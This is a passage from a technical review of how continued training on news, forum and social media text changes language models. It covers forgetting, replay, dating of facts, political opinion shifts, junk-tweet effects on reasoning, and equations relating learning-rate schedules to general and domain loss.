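The vector raised the LoRA model's editorial average from 44.47 to 46.02 but lowered the fully fine-tuned model's from 44.14 to 38.58. That model's topic score dropped from 72.40 to 42.28. Borggren and colleagues think the LoRA model benefited because its weights had stayed closer to those that Ministral's developers originally instruction-tuned, but they don't know why the vector harmed the other model. Scaling down the change from full fine-tuning, as Guerra and colleagues did, might help here too, but the Swedish experiments used the full change.

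Ministral's own instruction-tuned version, which had no extra news training, scored 29.28 on headlines. The LoRA model with the vector scored 29.76, so nearly all of its skill at headlines came from the vector. News training made more difference to leads (35.01 against 32.03), summaries (49.88 against 46.27) and the quiz (66.95 against 57.76).

### Newspapers, nonfiction and fiction

The Swedish experiments compare news with mixtures that contain news, so they don't show whether another source would have worked better. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares news with other sources for Norwegian. Norway's culture ministry had asked the National Library for evidence on what books and newspapers contribute to language models, to help it decide how to compensate authors.

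The researchers trained one 7-billion-weight model from scratch on a base collection without publisher-controlled books and newspapers. They then trained nine copies for another 10,000 steps, each on a different selection of publishers' text. Only one pair of models in the project started from the weights of an outside model, Mistral 7B, and the researchers didn't use that pair to test newspapers and books separately. The table shows the scores of the from-scratch model and three of its copies.

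| Skill | Before | Newspapers | Nonfiction books | Fiction books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.54 | 76.57 | 76.30 | 74.16 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.51 | 48.04 | 56.51 | 47.99 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.04 | 35.29 | 31.84 | 33.71 |
| World knowledge | 41.10 | 41.55 | 41.06 | 39.74 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.85 | 37.79 | 40.66 | 41.39 |
| Norwegian language | 38.28 | 58.16 | 52.48 | 41.18 |
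| Summarization | 32.45 | 29.26 | 29.52 | 28.41 |
| Translation | 41.55 | 52.85 | 38.88 | 37.29 |
| Variation and readability | 59.66 | 60.85 | 60.14 | 64.33 |
| **Change in total** | | **+6.4%** | **+3.2%** | **−1.4%** |

Newspapers helped most overall, nonfiction helped about half as much, and fiction lowered the total score but made the model's writing more varied. All of the gain from newspapers was in two skills, translation and Norwegian language (punctuation, grammar and idioms), while the other seven together declined slightly. Some of the gain may reflect easier access to abilities the model already had, since fine-tuning the same starting model on only about 5,000 instructions raised its Norwegian language score to 53.53 and its translation score to 58.83.

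Summarization and reading comprehension got worse with all three sources. None of these runs included replay, and the Swedish model trained on news alone also got worse at summaries. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because every copy trained for the same number of steps and so went through the 5.3 billion words of fiction more times than the 9 billion words of newspapers. The starting model had already trained on about 3 billion words of other newspaper text, which may be why more of it added so little world knowledge.

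Adding publishers' books and newspapers to the training data raised the total score by about 28 points for models trained from scratch, but by less than 3 for models that started from Mistral. The Mistral result is especially relevant to someone adapting an existing model. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral had already trained on so much text that more of it brought diminishing returns, or its undisclosed training data already contained similar material.

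### How news dates a model

Every fact in a news archive comes from a particular time, but prompts often don't include a date. Suppose an archive names one person as finance minister 900 times over nine years, and her successor 100 times over the following year. In a context without a date, the loss is lowest when the model gives the successor a probability of 0.10. Training on the whole archive would therefore teach the model to give the wrong name for the current minister.

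In an example from *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat was asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel, although the coach was Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, and the model's training data ended in September 2022, so the answer was already out of date at the model's cutoff.

A developer can reduce the problem by starting each training article with its publication date, so the model can learn different probabilities for different years. Prompts then need a date as well. A model trained to give only current answers may lose the older ones. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on 5,324 facts that changed between 2001 and 2023, such as who coached Tottenham Hotspur in each year. They concluded that the replay data should include historical facts if the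 model needs to keep them.

News is convenient for this kind of training because articles normally carry a publication date. General web text is harder to date. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) points out that the year a program collected a page doesn't show how old its facts are, because each year's collection also contains much older material.

Economists sometimes want a model trained on no text from after a certain date. If they use a current model to predict share prices from the news of 2015, its predictions may draw on later text about what happened next, an error called lookahead bias. Fine-tuning on news from 2015 wouldn't reliably remove that later information, so the usual solution is to train from scratch. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*,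 instead trained a model on web text in date order and saved a copy after each year of text. Their 2024 model averaged 58.1 percent on seven reasoning and language tests, against 69.2 percent for the similarly sized Gemma 3 4B, which had no date limit. The two models also differ in other ways, so the date limit may account for only part of that gap.

### Training on one month after another

Most developers have the opposite aim of keeping a model up to date. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated ten years of updates in *TiC-LM*. They trained models with 3 billion weights on web pages collected in May 2013, and then on 113 later monthly collections in order. The training text came from the general web, but one test set contained only pages from news sites.

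The table shows loss on that news, in nats per token, minus the loss of a reference model trained on all the months, so lower is better. The three columns cover news from before a model's latest training month, from about the same month, and from later months. Each column is an average over many pairs of models and test months.

| Training method | Older news | Same month | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|
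| New text only | 0.071 | −0.001 | 0.099 |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| Equal shares of every month so far | −0.009 | 0.013 | 0.105 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.107 |

A model trained only on new text had a loss about 0.10 nats higher on news from later months than on news from the latest month it was trained on, which corresponds to a perplexity about 10 percent higher. That difference roughly measures the benefit of keeping a model up to date. Training only on new text also raised the loss on older news by 0.07 nats. When half of each month's training tokens came from earlier months, this increase almost disappeared and the loss on current news stayed the same. Giving every month an equal share worked slightly better on older news but worse on current news, because by the end each new month made up less than 1 percent of the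 training text.

News changed faster than encyclopedic text. For Wikipedia pages in the same experiment, the loss was only 0.04 nats higher for later months than for the current one. Replaying old text is also less useful where that text is obsolete. It made the models worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library.

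These losses cover every token, so they include changes in page layout and in the mix of websites as well as in the news. When Li and colleagues measured only proper nouns in Wikipedia text, models trained without replay stayed competitive even on older material. The models seem to have forgotten fewer facts than the overall losses suggest, partly because newer web pages still mention old ones.

### Separating new facts from better answers

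Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tested factual knowledge directly. They continued training six models of 1 to 8 billion weights on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff, then asked the models true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and counts each possible answer equally.

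Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average gain was 0.043. Five also improved on questions about earlier events, by 0.027 on average. Öncel and colleagues attribute this second gain to a form of replay, since 60 to 70 percent of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier collections.

The averages don't show losses on individual questions. OLMo 2 7B changed 11.8 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 6.0 percent from right to wrong on multiple-choice questions about events after its cutoff. For earlier events, the figures were 7.8 and 5.7 percent. Not all of these losses are forgotten facts, since a model that is guessing will also change some right answers to wrong ones.

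The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B in three steps, each on text from one half-year.

| Events from | Before training | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 |

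The score on the oldest questions ended where it began, so losses did not accumulate over repeated updates. More surprisingly, 0.059 of the 0.082 total gain for early 2025 (bottom row) came from the first step, when the model had seen no text from 2025. Similarly, when the researchers asked all six models about articles published after the training data ended, the average gain was still 0.028.

Much of the improvement on "new" events therefore can't come from training on reports of them. The models may have learned background that makes later events easier to predict, or become better at this kind of question. A developer who fine-tunes on recent news can check by including questions about events after the corpus ends. Only improvement beyond the gain on those questions is good evidence that the model has learned the news.

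## Choosing forum and social media posts

Unlike encyclopedia articles and news reports, forum and social media posts are unedited. Many different people write them, mostly in the first person, with slang, jokes, arguments and typing errors. Fine-tuning on posts can change a model's style, the opinions it expresses and its scores on reasoning tests. The evidence is reasonably clear for style but weaker for opinions and reasoning scores.

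Posts are also short. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, worked with a million posts from X (formerly Twitter) with a median length of about 30 tokens, while the Swedish news articles averaged about 580. In the mixture account, moving all of a model's weight to the right kind of text lowers the loss by at most a fixed number of nats per document, which is negligible per token in a long article. In a 30-token tweet, the reduction could reach 0.05 nats per token if that kind of text starts with a weight of 0.20, and 0.46 if it starts with one in a million. A large drop in loss on tweets may therefore mean only that the model now gives tweets as a kind of text a higher probability. Putting a page of other posts in front of each test post, for both the original and the tuned model, would largely remove this effect.

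Many posts make sense only as replies. If a developer shuffles a forum's posts individually, the model has to predict each answer without the question, which creates uncertainty that training can't remove. Keeping each thread together, with every reply after the post it answers, avoids this problem and gives the model longer documents.

### Imitating tweets and replies

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, compared tweets by people with tweets by GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. They started with 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics, such as Brexit and climate change. GPT-4o described the topic and stance of each tweet, then wrote a new tweet from the description. The researchers repeated this last step with versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned for five passes on up to 2,000 other tweets on random topics.

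They measured the difference in each feature with the rank-biserial correlation. If $g$ is the value of a feature in a randomly chosen generated tweet and $h$ its value in a randomly chosen human one, then

$$R = P(g > h) - P(g < h)$$

A value of 1 means that every generated tweet has more of the feature than every human tweet, and 0 means that neither group tends to have more. The researchers treated values between −0.1 and 0.1 as showing no real difference.

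| Feature | GPT-4o before fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length in characters | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters relative to lower case | −0.15 | −0.18 |

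Fine-tuning nearly eliminated most of the differences. The average length fell from about 210 characters to 150, compared with 140 for the human tweets. The main exception was hashtags, which the model went from overusing to underusing. The choice of tweets may explain this. Some of the human tweets came from collections that had selected them by hashtag, so every human tweet about feminism contained at least one hashtag from a fixed list. The tweets used for fine-tuning covered random topics and probably had fewer hashtags. The tuned model may therefore have matched its training data well and still used fewer hashtags than the human tweets in the comparison.

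Part of the original difference in contractions may come from the measurement, because people often leave out the apostrophe and the software that counted contractions doesn't recognize "cant" as one.

Chat models rarely swear. After fine-tuning, the models in this study swore about as often as people did, although the training tweets had passed OpenAI's content filter. A few thousand short posts are unlikely to have taught the models how people swear on social media. They probably learned this in pretraining, and fine-tuning made swearing likely again after instruction tuning had suppressed it. Much of the shift in style may have the same explanation.

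Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, with less encouraging results, in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real posts in the style of particular users. The posts came from X, Bluesky (a similar platform) and a Reddit forum about politics. Eight of the models had between 4 and 8 billion weights, and the ninth had 70 billion.

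The researchers gave each model more help in steps. They began with a bare request, then added, in order, a description of the user, ten of the user's earlier replies, and other past posts relevant to the conversation. They fine-tuned the model last. To judge the results, they trained a classifier to tell generated replies from human ones. An accuracy of 50 percent would mean that the classifier could only guess.

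When the models were given only the description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model on every platform. Adding the ten example replies lowered its accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 points, and adding the relevant past posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect. It helped some instruction-tuned models, but it often made the replies of base models easier to recognize.

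These results conflict less than they seem. Dawkins and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a topic and a stance, so fine-tuning was its main source of information about what ordinary tweets look like. The models that Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned had ten examples and several past posts in their context. A base model can continue in the style of that much context without further training, which leaves less for fine-tuning to add. An instruction-tuned model starts further from the way people write, so it has more to gain. This fits the large improvement in GPT-4o, which is instruction-tuned.

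A model can write a plausible tweet on a subject if it has learned only how the platform's users generally write, but replying in one person's manner requires learning how that person writes. Fine-tuning on the replies of hundreds of users may instead pull the model toward the average user.

The measures also differ in what they can detect, because Dawkins and colleagues compared one feature at a time, whereas a classifier can use any combination of features. Suppose people put emojis mainly in short, joking posts, while a model spreads the same number evenly over all its posts. The average emoji counts could match, but a classifier could still learn to tell the two apart. In the replies that Pagan and colleagues studied, the better methods corrected surface habits such as the number of hashtags, but differences in emotional tone persisted. Average word length then became the classifier's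 most useful clue.

As the models' replies became more human in style and harder to recognize as machine-written, they became less similar in meaning to what the real users had written. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. All the models generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely words and may have made their replies less varied than people's.

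Neither study measured the loss on held-out posts, so we don't know how much closer fine-tuning brought the models' next-token probabilities to the distribution of text on the platform. The results suggest starting with a base model and putting several real posts in its prompt to generate forum-style text. Fine-tuning is worthwhile if it improves on that when both models are given the same prompt.

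### Opinions from partisan text

People on a political forum often share opinions as well as a writing style. Training a model on their posts makes statements they would agree with more probable. It is harder to establish whether the model's output also reflects those opinions in other contexts.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment on this question in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six corpora of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and the same three categories from Reddit. The centrist Reddit corpus came from forums that weren't about politics. They used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, to avoid creating hateful models.

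They continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus. RoBERTa is a masked model, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-2 is an autoregressive model, the kind people now fine-tune to generate text. They then scored both models with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives one score for social values, from liberal to conservative, and one for economic values, from left to right. Each score runs from −10 to 10.

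Left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in its own political direction. For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points on average and news changed it by 0.64. News changed the economic score more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. The researchers suggest that people on social media argue more about social questions, while the press covers the economy more.

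The averages are hard to interpret. Left-leaning Reddit text alone moved RoBERTa's social score by 6 points, from 2.97 to −3.03, so the average size of the changes from the three Reddit corpora must be at least 2 points, more than the published 1.60. Movements in opposite directions may cancel in the published figure, which would then understate how far each corpus moved the model. Most of the individual shifts were small, and using more text or more passes did not push RoBERTa to the extremes of the scale.

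The researchers also gave the two models the questionnaire in different ways. For RoBERTa, they put each statement in a prompt ending "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree" in the gap. For GPT-2, they generated ten free responses to each statement and used another model to judge whether each response agreed with the statement. The size of a shift in RoBERTa is therefore weak evidence of the size to expect in GPT-2 or a current model.

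With both methods, other changes can look like a change of opinion. Suppose RoBERTa gives the words for agreement a total probability of 0.40 in the gap and the words for disagreement 0.35. Training on a forum where people often argue could reverse the order by making "disagree" more likely, whatever the statement is about. GPT-2's responses often hardly addressed the statement. One response to the statement that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker was about women entrepreneurs and who gets hired for technology jobs.

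Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics have faulted the questionnaire for vague statements, unclear scoring, a bias toward libertarian results and a focus on Western debates. They found similar results with a second questionnaire, but that wouldn't correct for a general change in how often a model agrees with statements.

Their tests of practical tasks depend less on the questionnaire. They trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to recognize misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. The original RoBERTa scored 88.80 percent, while the versions trained on left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit text scored 87.84 and 86.01 percent. In a separate test on hate speech, the models trained on left-leaning text were one to two points better than the others at recognizing attacks on Black people. These differences are small, but they show that the choice of corpus can affect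 uses other than generating posts.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured opinions more reliably than earlier work in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, and combined each version with 12 prompts. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. A model that tends to agree with everything also agrees with the opposite of each statement, so its answers largely cancel out and its score stays near zero.

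The researchers also estimated how often documents in the training data supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as environmental protection and restrictions on migration. The models' outputs tended to favour the same policies as their training data, with a correlation of 0.88. Most of the base models already showed this relationship, so instruction tuning can't be its only cause.

This is evidence of a link between training text and opinion, but the researchers did not test whether changing the text changes the opinion. The three model families were trained on separate data with similar political content, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between policies. It doesn't show that a model trained on an opposing corpus would take the opposing view.

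Training on a partisan forum could have a noticeable effect, perhaps because most of its posts might lean clearly left or right, compared with only about 5 percent of the documents that Ceron and colleagues sampled from pretraining data. A developer who wants the forum's style without its opinions can ask the model the same questions before and after training, in many wordings, using some prompts that resemble forum threads and others that don't. If the answers change only in the forum-like prompts, the model has mainly learned what the forum's members would say.

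### Short, popular tweets and test scores

Xing and colleagues measured changes in benchmark scores to test whether low-quality posts also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. They call the idea "Brain Rot", after a popular term for the effect of trivial online content on people.

The researchers defined junk tweets in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk tweet had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control tweets had more than 100 tokens and none of these responses. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into junk (such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and lifestyle boasts) and high-quality text. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76 percent of the time.

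Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. The researchers trained four models on junk tweets, control tweets or mixtures of the two, for three passes, using the ordinary next-token loss. All four had already been instruction-tuned, and after the tweets the researchers trained them on another 5,000 instruction examples. They also trained the original models on those examples, to isolate the effect of the tweets.

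The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with the engagement version. The reasoning column gives the percentage of hard school science questions the model answered correctly when told to think step by step. The long-context column covers tasks such as finding facts in a text of about 4,000 tokens. For harmful requests, a higher score means riskier responses. The psychopathy score comes from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations.

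| Training text | Reasoning | Long context | Harmful requests | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| Control tweets only | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| Junk only | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

The reasoning score fell steadily from 72.1 to 57.2 as the share of junk rose. This pattern makes it unlikely that the result comes from one unlucky training run. The other models' reasoning scores fell less, by about 4 to 7 points between control tweets and junk.

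The quality version had a weaker effect. The reasoning score fell from about 77 with no tweets to 67.7 after training on junk alone, but it stayed at about 77 for every mixture with at least 20 percent high-quality tweets.

Training on the control tweets alone also raised the model's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total rise. This score seems too erratic to support a general conclusion, since it fell when the share of junk rose from 20 to 50 percent, and the jump appeared only in Llama. In Qwen3 4B, training on the same control tweets lowered it from 21.5 to 0.8. Fine-tuning can shift such trait scores even when the training text has nothing to do with personality.

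Two further controls help separate the effect of junk from that of any additional training. The researchers trained Llama on the same amount of general web text, and on randomly chosen tweets. The reasoning score was 66.6 after the web text and 66.8 after the random tweets. Just over half of the drop from 77.2 to 57.2 therefore also occurred with ordinary web text, which leaves about 9 points specific to junk.

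For long-context tasks, the kind of text mattered more. The web text left the score at 90.3, while the random tweets lowered it to 76.4, most of the way to the 71.0 for junk. About half of the random tweets had 30 tokens or fewer. Predicting a post that short never requires information from thousands of tokens earlier, so the model may have become worse at using such distant information. This result may be more useful than the junk comparison to someone considering a social media corpus, because few such corpora consist entirely of viral posts. In this collection, less than 3 percent of tweets had more than 500 responses.

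The control tweets matched the junk tweets in total tokens, but the junk tweets were much shorter, so there were more than three times as many of them. The junk tweets were also more negative in tone and used "I" and "me" more often. The researchers checked whether repetition could explain the result, but the control tweets contained more duplicates, and the two sets had about the same range of vocabulary.

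Short posts account for some of the reasoning failures, but not all. When the researchers selected junk only by length, the model got 402 of 1,172 questions wrong and gave no reasoning for 30 percent of those wrong answers. When they selected by both length and popularity, it got 501 wrong and gave no reasoning for 75 percent of them. It isn't clear why popularity matters, but popular tweets may be more likely than other short tweets to state a conclusion without explaining it.

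Part of the decline therefore looks like a change in how the model answers. Failures became much less common when the model revised its answers several times using GPT-4o-mini's feedback on missing steps and other mistakes. This doesn't prove the ability was intact, since the feedback also corrected facts and logic. The model made more errors than before when the feedback was its own.

More instruction tuning helped only partly. After 50,000 examples, the gap with the untouched model had narrowed from 20 points to 17.3 in reasoning and from about 23 points to 9 in long-context performance. Further training on clean web text helped less.

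The experiment used instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't show what the same tweets would do to a base model that later goes through full instruction tuning. Training an instruction-tuned model on raw text can damage its ability to follow instructions, as it did with the drilling reports. Llama's long-context score was 80.7 after training on control tweets and 29.6 after training on junk tweets. When the researchers then repeated the instruction tuning with 5,000 examples, the scores rose to 90.9 and 71.8, so much of the apparent loss of ability was a loss of instruction following.

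The corpus was also very small, about 1/7,000 the size of the Swedish news corpus. Such a large change in benchmark scores from so little text suggests that the training settings were harsh for these models, and the researchers' own tests support this. With a learning rate ten times higher, control tweets lowered the long-context score to 40.3, far below the result for pure junk at the original rate. With a rate ten times lower, the score was 91.9 after control tweets and 87.6 after junk. The learning rate mattered more than the choice between control and junk tweets. But the model also learned less about the tweets at the lower rate, where its training loss reached only 3.03 nats, compared with 2.20 at the highest rate.

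The experiment gives good reason to test a model on reasoning and long-context tasks after fine-tuning it on short posts, and to avoid choosing posts by popularity. It is weaker evidence that social media text in a large, mixed corpus does lasting harm to a model.

### Forum threads rewritten as exercises

Viral tweets are an extreme case. Xing and colleagues note that Reddit organizes its discussions by topic and that its threads can contain long arguments and explanations, and they caution against applying their results to other platforms.

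Question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange differ even more from viral tweets. A typical page has a question, one or more answers, and votes on those answers. This layout resembles the prompts and responses of supervised fine-tuning, so even the ordinary next-token loss gives a model training in answering questions. The model can still forget other things. Developers can also use the votes to keep only well-rated answers. Popularity means something different here than it does on X because readers vote at least partly on correctness, but a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

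A developer can also keep a forum's useful content and discard its style. For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues selected Reddit forums on academic subjects and paired each original post with a comment. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the pairs as multiple-choice questions with answers, in seven formats for variety. This produced 21.6 billion tokens, of which they used 5.9 billion, about 6 percent of the midtraining mix.

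To test the Reddit questions, they trained two copies of an earlier version of the model, one on 10 billion tokens of web text and the other on 5 billion tokens of web text and 5 billion tokens of the questions.

| Benchmark | Web text only | Web text and Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions, multiple choice) | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC (science questions, multiple choice) | 78.1 | 80.7 |
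| Questions with free answers | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| Basic skills | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| MBPP (programming, several languages) | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 16.0 | 14.5 |

The Reddit questions improved the multiple-choice scores by about three points, but most of the other scores fell slightly, including those for free-response questions. This suggests that the model learned something about the multiple-choice format. If it had mainly learned new facts, the free-response scores should have improved too. The result fits the developers' aim, since they made the material specifically for multiple-choice tests.

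The rewritten questions averaged about 58 tokens, shorter than the control tweets in the junk experiment. Short documents therefore don't always lower test scores, at least when the other half of the training text is ordinary web pages. But the two experiments differ in nearly every other respect, including the stage of training and the amount of text, so they can't show that rewriting prevents the harm that tweets caused.

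Ettinger and colleagues compared the questions with web text, not with the original threads, so their test doesn't show how much the rewriting added to what the threads already contained. A developer could find out by training one copy of a model on the raw threads and another on the rewritten version, with the same number of tokens and the same share of general text. Testing both on free answers as well as multiple-choice questions would show whether the rewriting had taught more than a format. A model trained only on the rewritten version would be unlikely to write like a forum member, so it would suit someone who wants a forum's knowledge without its tone.

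## Setting the learning rate, the length of training and the weights to train

The learning rate and the number of training steps largely determine how far a model's predictions shift toward the new corpus and how much worse the model gets on the text it handled before. In the experiment with viral tweets, changing the learning rate tenfold affected the model more than replacing junk tweets with ordinary ones. A developer also has to decide whether to train all the weights or only a small set of added LoRA weights.

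The learning rate normally follows a schedule. It usually rises from near zero to a peak over the first steps, then may fall gradually, often along a cosine curve, or stay constant and fall only near the end. Researchers call this decrease annealing. Most developers anneal the rate to almost zero at the end of pretraining because this lowers the loss.

### Two reference curves

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, looked for an equation that predicts the loss at every step of continued pretraining. They pretrained models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights on FineWeb, which is general web text, then continued training on Knowledge-Pile, a set of web pages chosen for specialist knowledge. Throughout, they measured the loss on held-out text from FineWeb (the general loss) and from Knowledge-Pile (the domain loss).

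They compared each run with two reference curves. One is the loss the model would have had if it had stayed on FineWeb with the same learning rates. The other is the loss of a model trained on Knowledge-Pile from the start, with the same settings for the whole combined length.

When the corpus changes, the observed loss lies on the first curve, because the model has trained only on FineWeb. It then moves toward the second curve, which is lower for the domain loss and higher for the general loss, so the domain loss falls and the general loss rises. Wang and colleagues expect the observed loss to reach the second curve only after infinitely many steps.

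The gap between the observed loss and the first curve is the distribution shift. When the corpus was switched at different points in pretraining, with the learning rate held constant, the gap grew in almost the same way from every starting point, quickly at first and then more slowly. It was also nearly the same size for models with 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion weights. The shift clearly depended on the corpus, and was stronger for a collection of legal text than for Knowledge-Pile.

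### The equation

The first reference curve comes from an earlier result for ordinary pretraining by Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*. It uses two sums over the learning rates $\eta_i$ of all the steps so far:

$$S_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \eta_i \qquad\qquad S_2 = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{1-\lambda^{t-k+1}}{1-\lambda}\,\left(\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k\right)$$

$S_1$ is the learning rate summed over the training steps, a rough measure of how much training the model has had. For example, ten thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.0002 give an $S_1$ of 2.

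$S_2$ measures annealing. Each cut in the learning rate adds to it at that step and every later one, by a slightly smaller amount each time because $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. With the value of 0.999 that Wang and colleagues used, a cut eventually contributes 1,000 times its size, so lowering the rate from 0.0002 to zero adds at most 0.2. Raising the rate subtracts from $S_2$ in the same way. Annealing is usually thought to help because large steps keep the weights bouncing around a low point in the loss, while smaller steps let them settle into it.

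Wang and colleagues split both sums into the part from the old corpus and the part from the new one, and added a term for the shift:

$$L = L_0 + A\left(S_1^{\text{old}} + S_1^{\text{new}}\right)^{-a} - C_1 S_2^{\text{old}} - C_2 S_2^{\text{new}} + B\left(1 - \left(1 + E\,S_1^{\text{new}}\right)^{-b}\right)$$

$L_0$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training at a constant rate. The term with $A$ is the part that further training can still remove, and $a$ sets how quickly it shrinks. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how much annealing on the old and new corpora, respectively, reduces the loss. $B$ is the largest possible shift, which is positive for the general loss and negative for the domain loss. $E$ and $b$ set how fast the shift approaches that limit. The general loss and the domain loss each have their own constants.

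In one set of fits, the equation accounted for 99.4 percent of the variation in the general loss and 99.9 percent in the domain loss. Such a close fit is not very surprising, because loss curves are smooth and the equation has eight adjustable constants. Constants fitted on some schedules also predicted the loss on others, which is better evidence for the equation. Wang and colleagues have no theoretical derivation for it.

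### When the general loss recovers

A version of the equation fitted to runs with different amounts of replay provides numbers for the general loss. With no replay, the largest possible shift is

$$0.276 \times \left(1 - e^{-3.238}\right) \approx 0.265 \text{ nats per token}$$

The other constants needed are $L_0 = 3.067$, $A = 0.480$, $a = 0.510$ and $E = 99.35$. The published fit gives no value for $b$, so take it to be 0.3 for the sake of an example. After 10,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.0002, $S_1^{\text{new}}$ is 2 and the shift is

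$$0.265 \times \left(1 - (1 + 99.35 \times 2)^{-0.3}\right) \approx 0.211 \text{ nats per token}$$

The table applies the same calculation to two hypothetical models, one pretrained for 40,000 steps at this rate and the other for 8,000. Neither has been annealed. Each step covers about 4 million tokens.

| Steps on the new corpus | Shift | General loss after 40,000 steps of pretraining | General loss after 8,000 steps of pretraining |
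|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.233 | 3.445 |
| 100 | 0.074 | 3.307 | 3.517 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 3.390 | 3.581 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 3.426 | 3.528 |
| 100,000 | 0.238 | 3.393 | 3.405 |
| No limit | 0.265 | 3.332 | 3.332 |

More than half of the possible shift occurs in the first 1,000 steps, so stopping a long run slightly earlier would do little to protect the general loss. For both models, this loss rises at first, then falls because the models also learn things from the new corpus that hold for text in general, such as grammar and common facts. The equation represents this improvement through the term with $A$, which keeps shrinking whichever corpus the model trains on.

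The model with little pretraining still had a lot of this kind to learn. Its general loss returns to the starting value after a little over 40,000 steps and then falls below it. Wang and colleagues call the number of steps needed to return to the starting value the turning length. The general loss of the model with more pretraining never returns to its starting value of 3.233, because even unlimited training would leave it at 3.332.

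With a constant learning rate, the general loss can recover only if the part of it that further training can remove, $A\,(S_1^{\text{old}})^{-a}$, is larger than the largest possible shift. With these constants, this condition holds when pretraining lasted fewer than about 16,000 steps, or 64 billion tokens. This limit doesn't depend on the assumed value of $b$. It would be higher for a corpus closer to the original data and lower for a more specialized one.

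Current open models have trained on trillions of tokens, so a developer who uses no replay will probably see a lasting rise in the general loss. The exact limit can't be applied to those models, because the fit comes from much smaller ones and a different mix of text. If the absolute shift is the same at every size, it would matter more for a large model, which has less general loss left to remove. But Wang and colleagues tested no model with more than 1.7 billion weights.

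### Choosing the peak rate and the number of steps

According to the equation, a higher peak learning rate makes the domain loss fall faster and the general loss rise faster. More steps lower the domain loss further, while the general loss follows one of the patterns above. No setting is best for both losses, so a developer has to decide how much each one matters.

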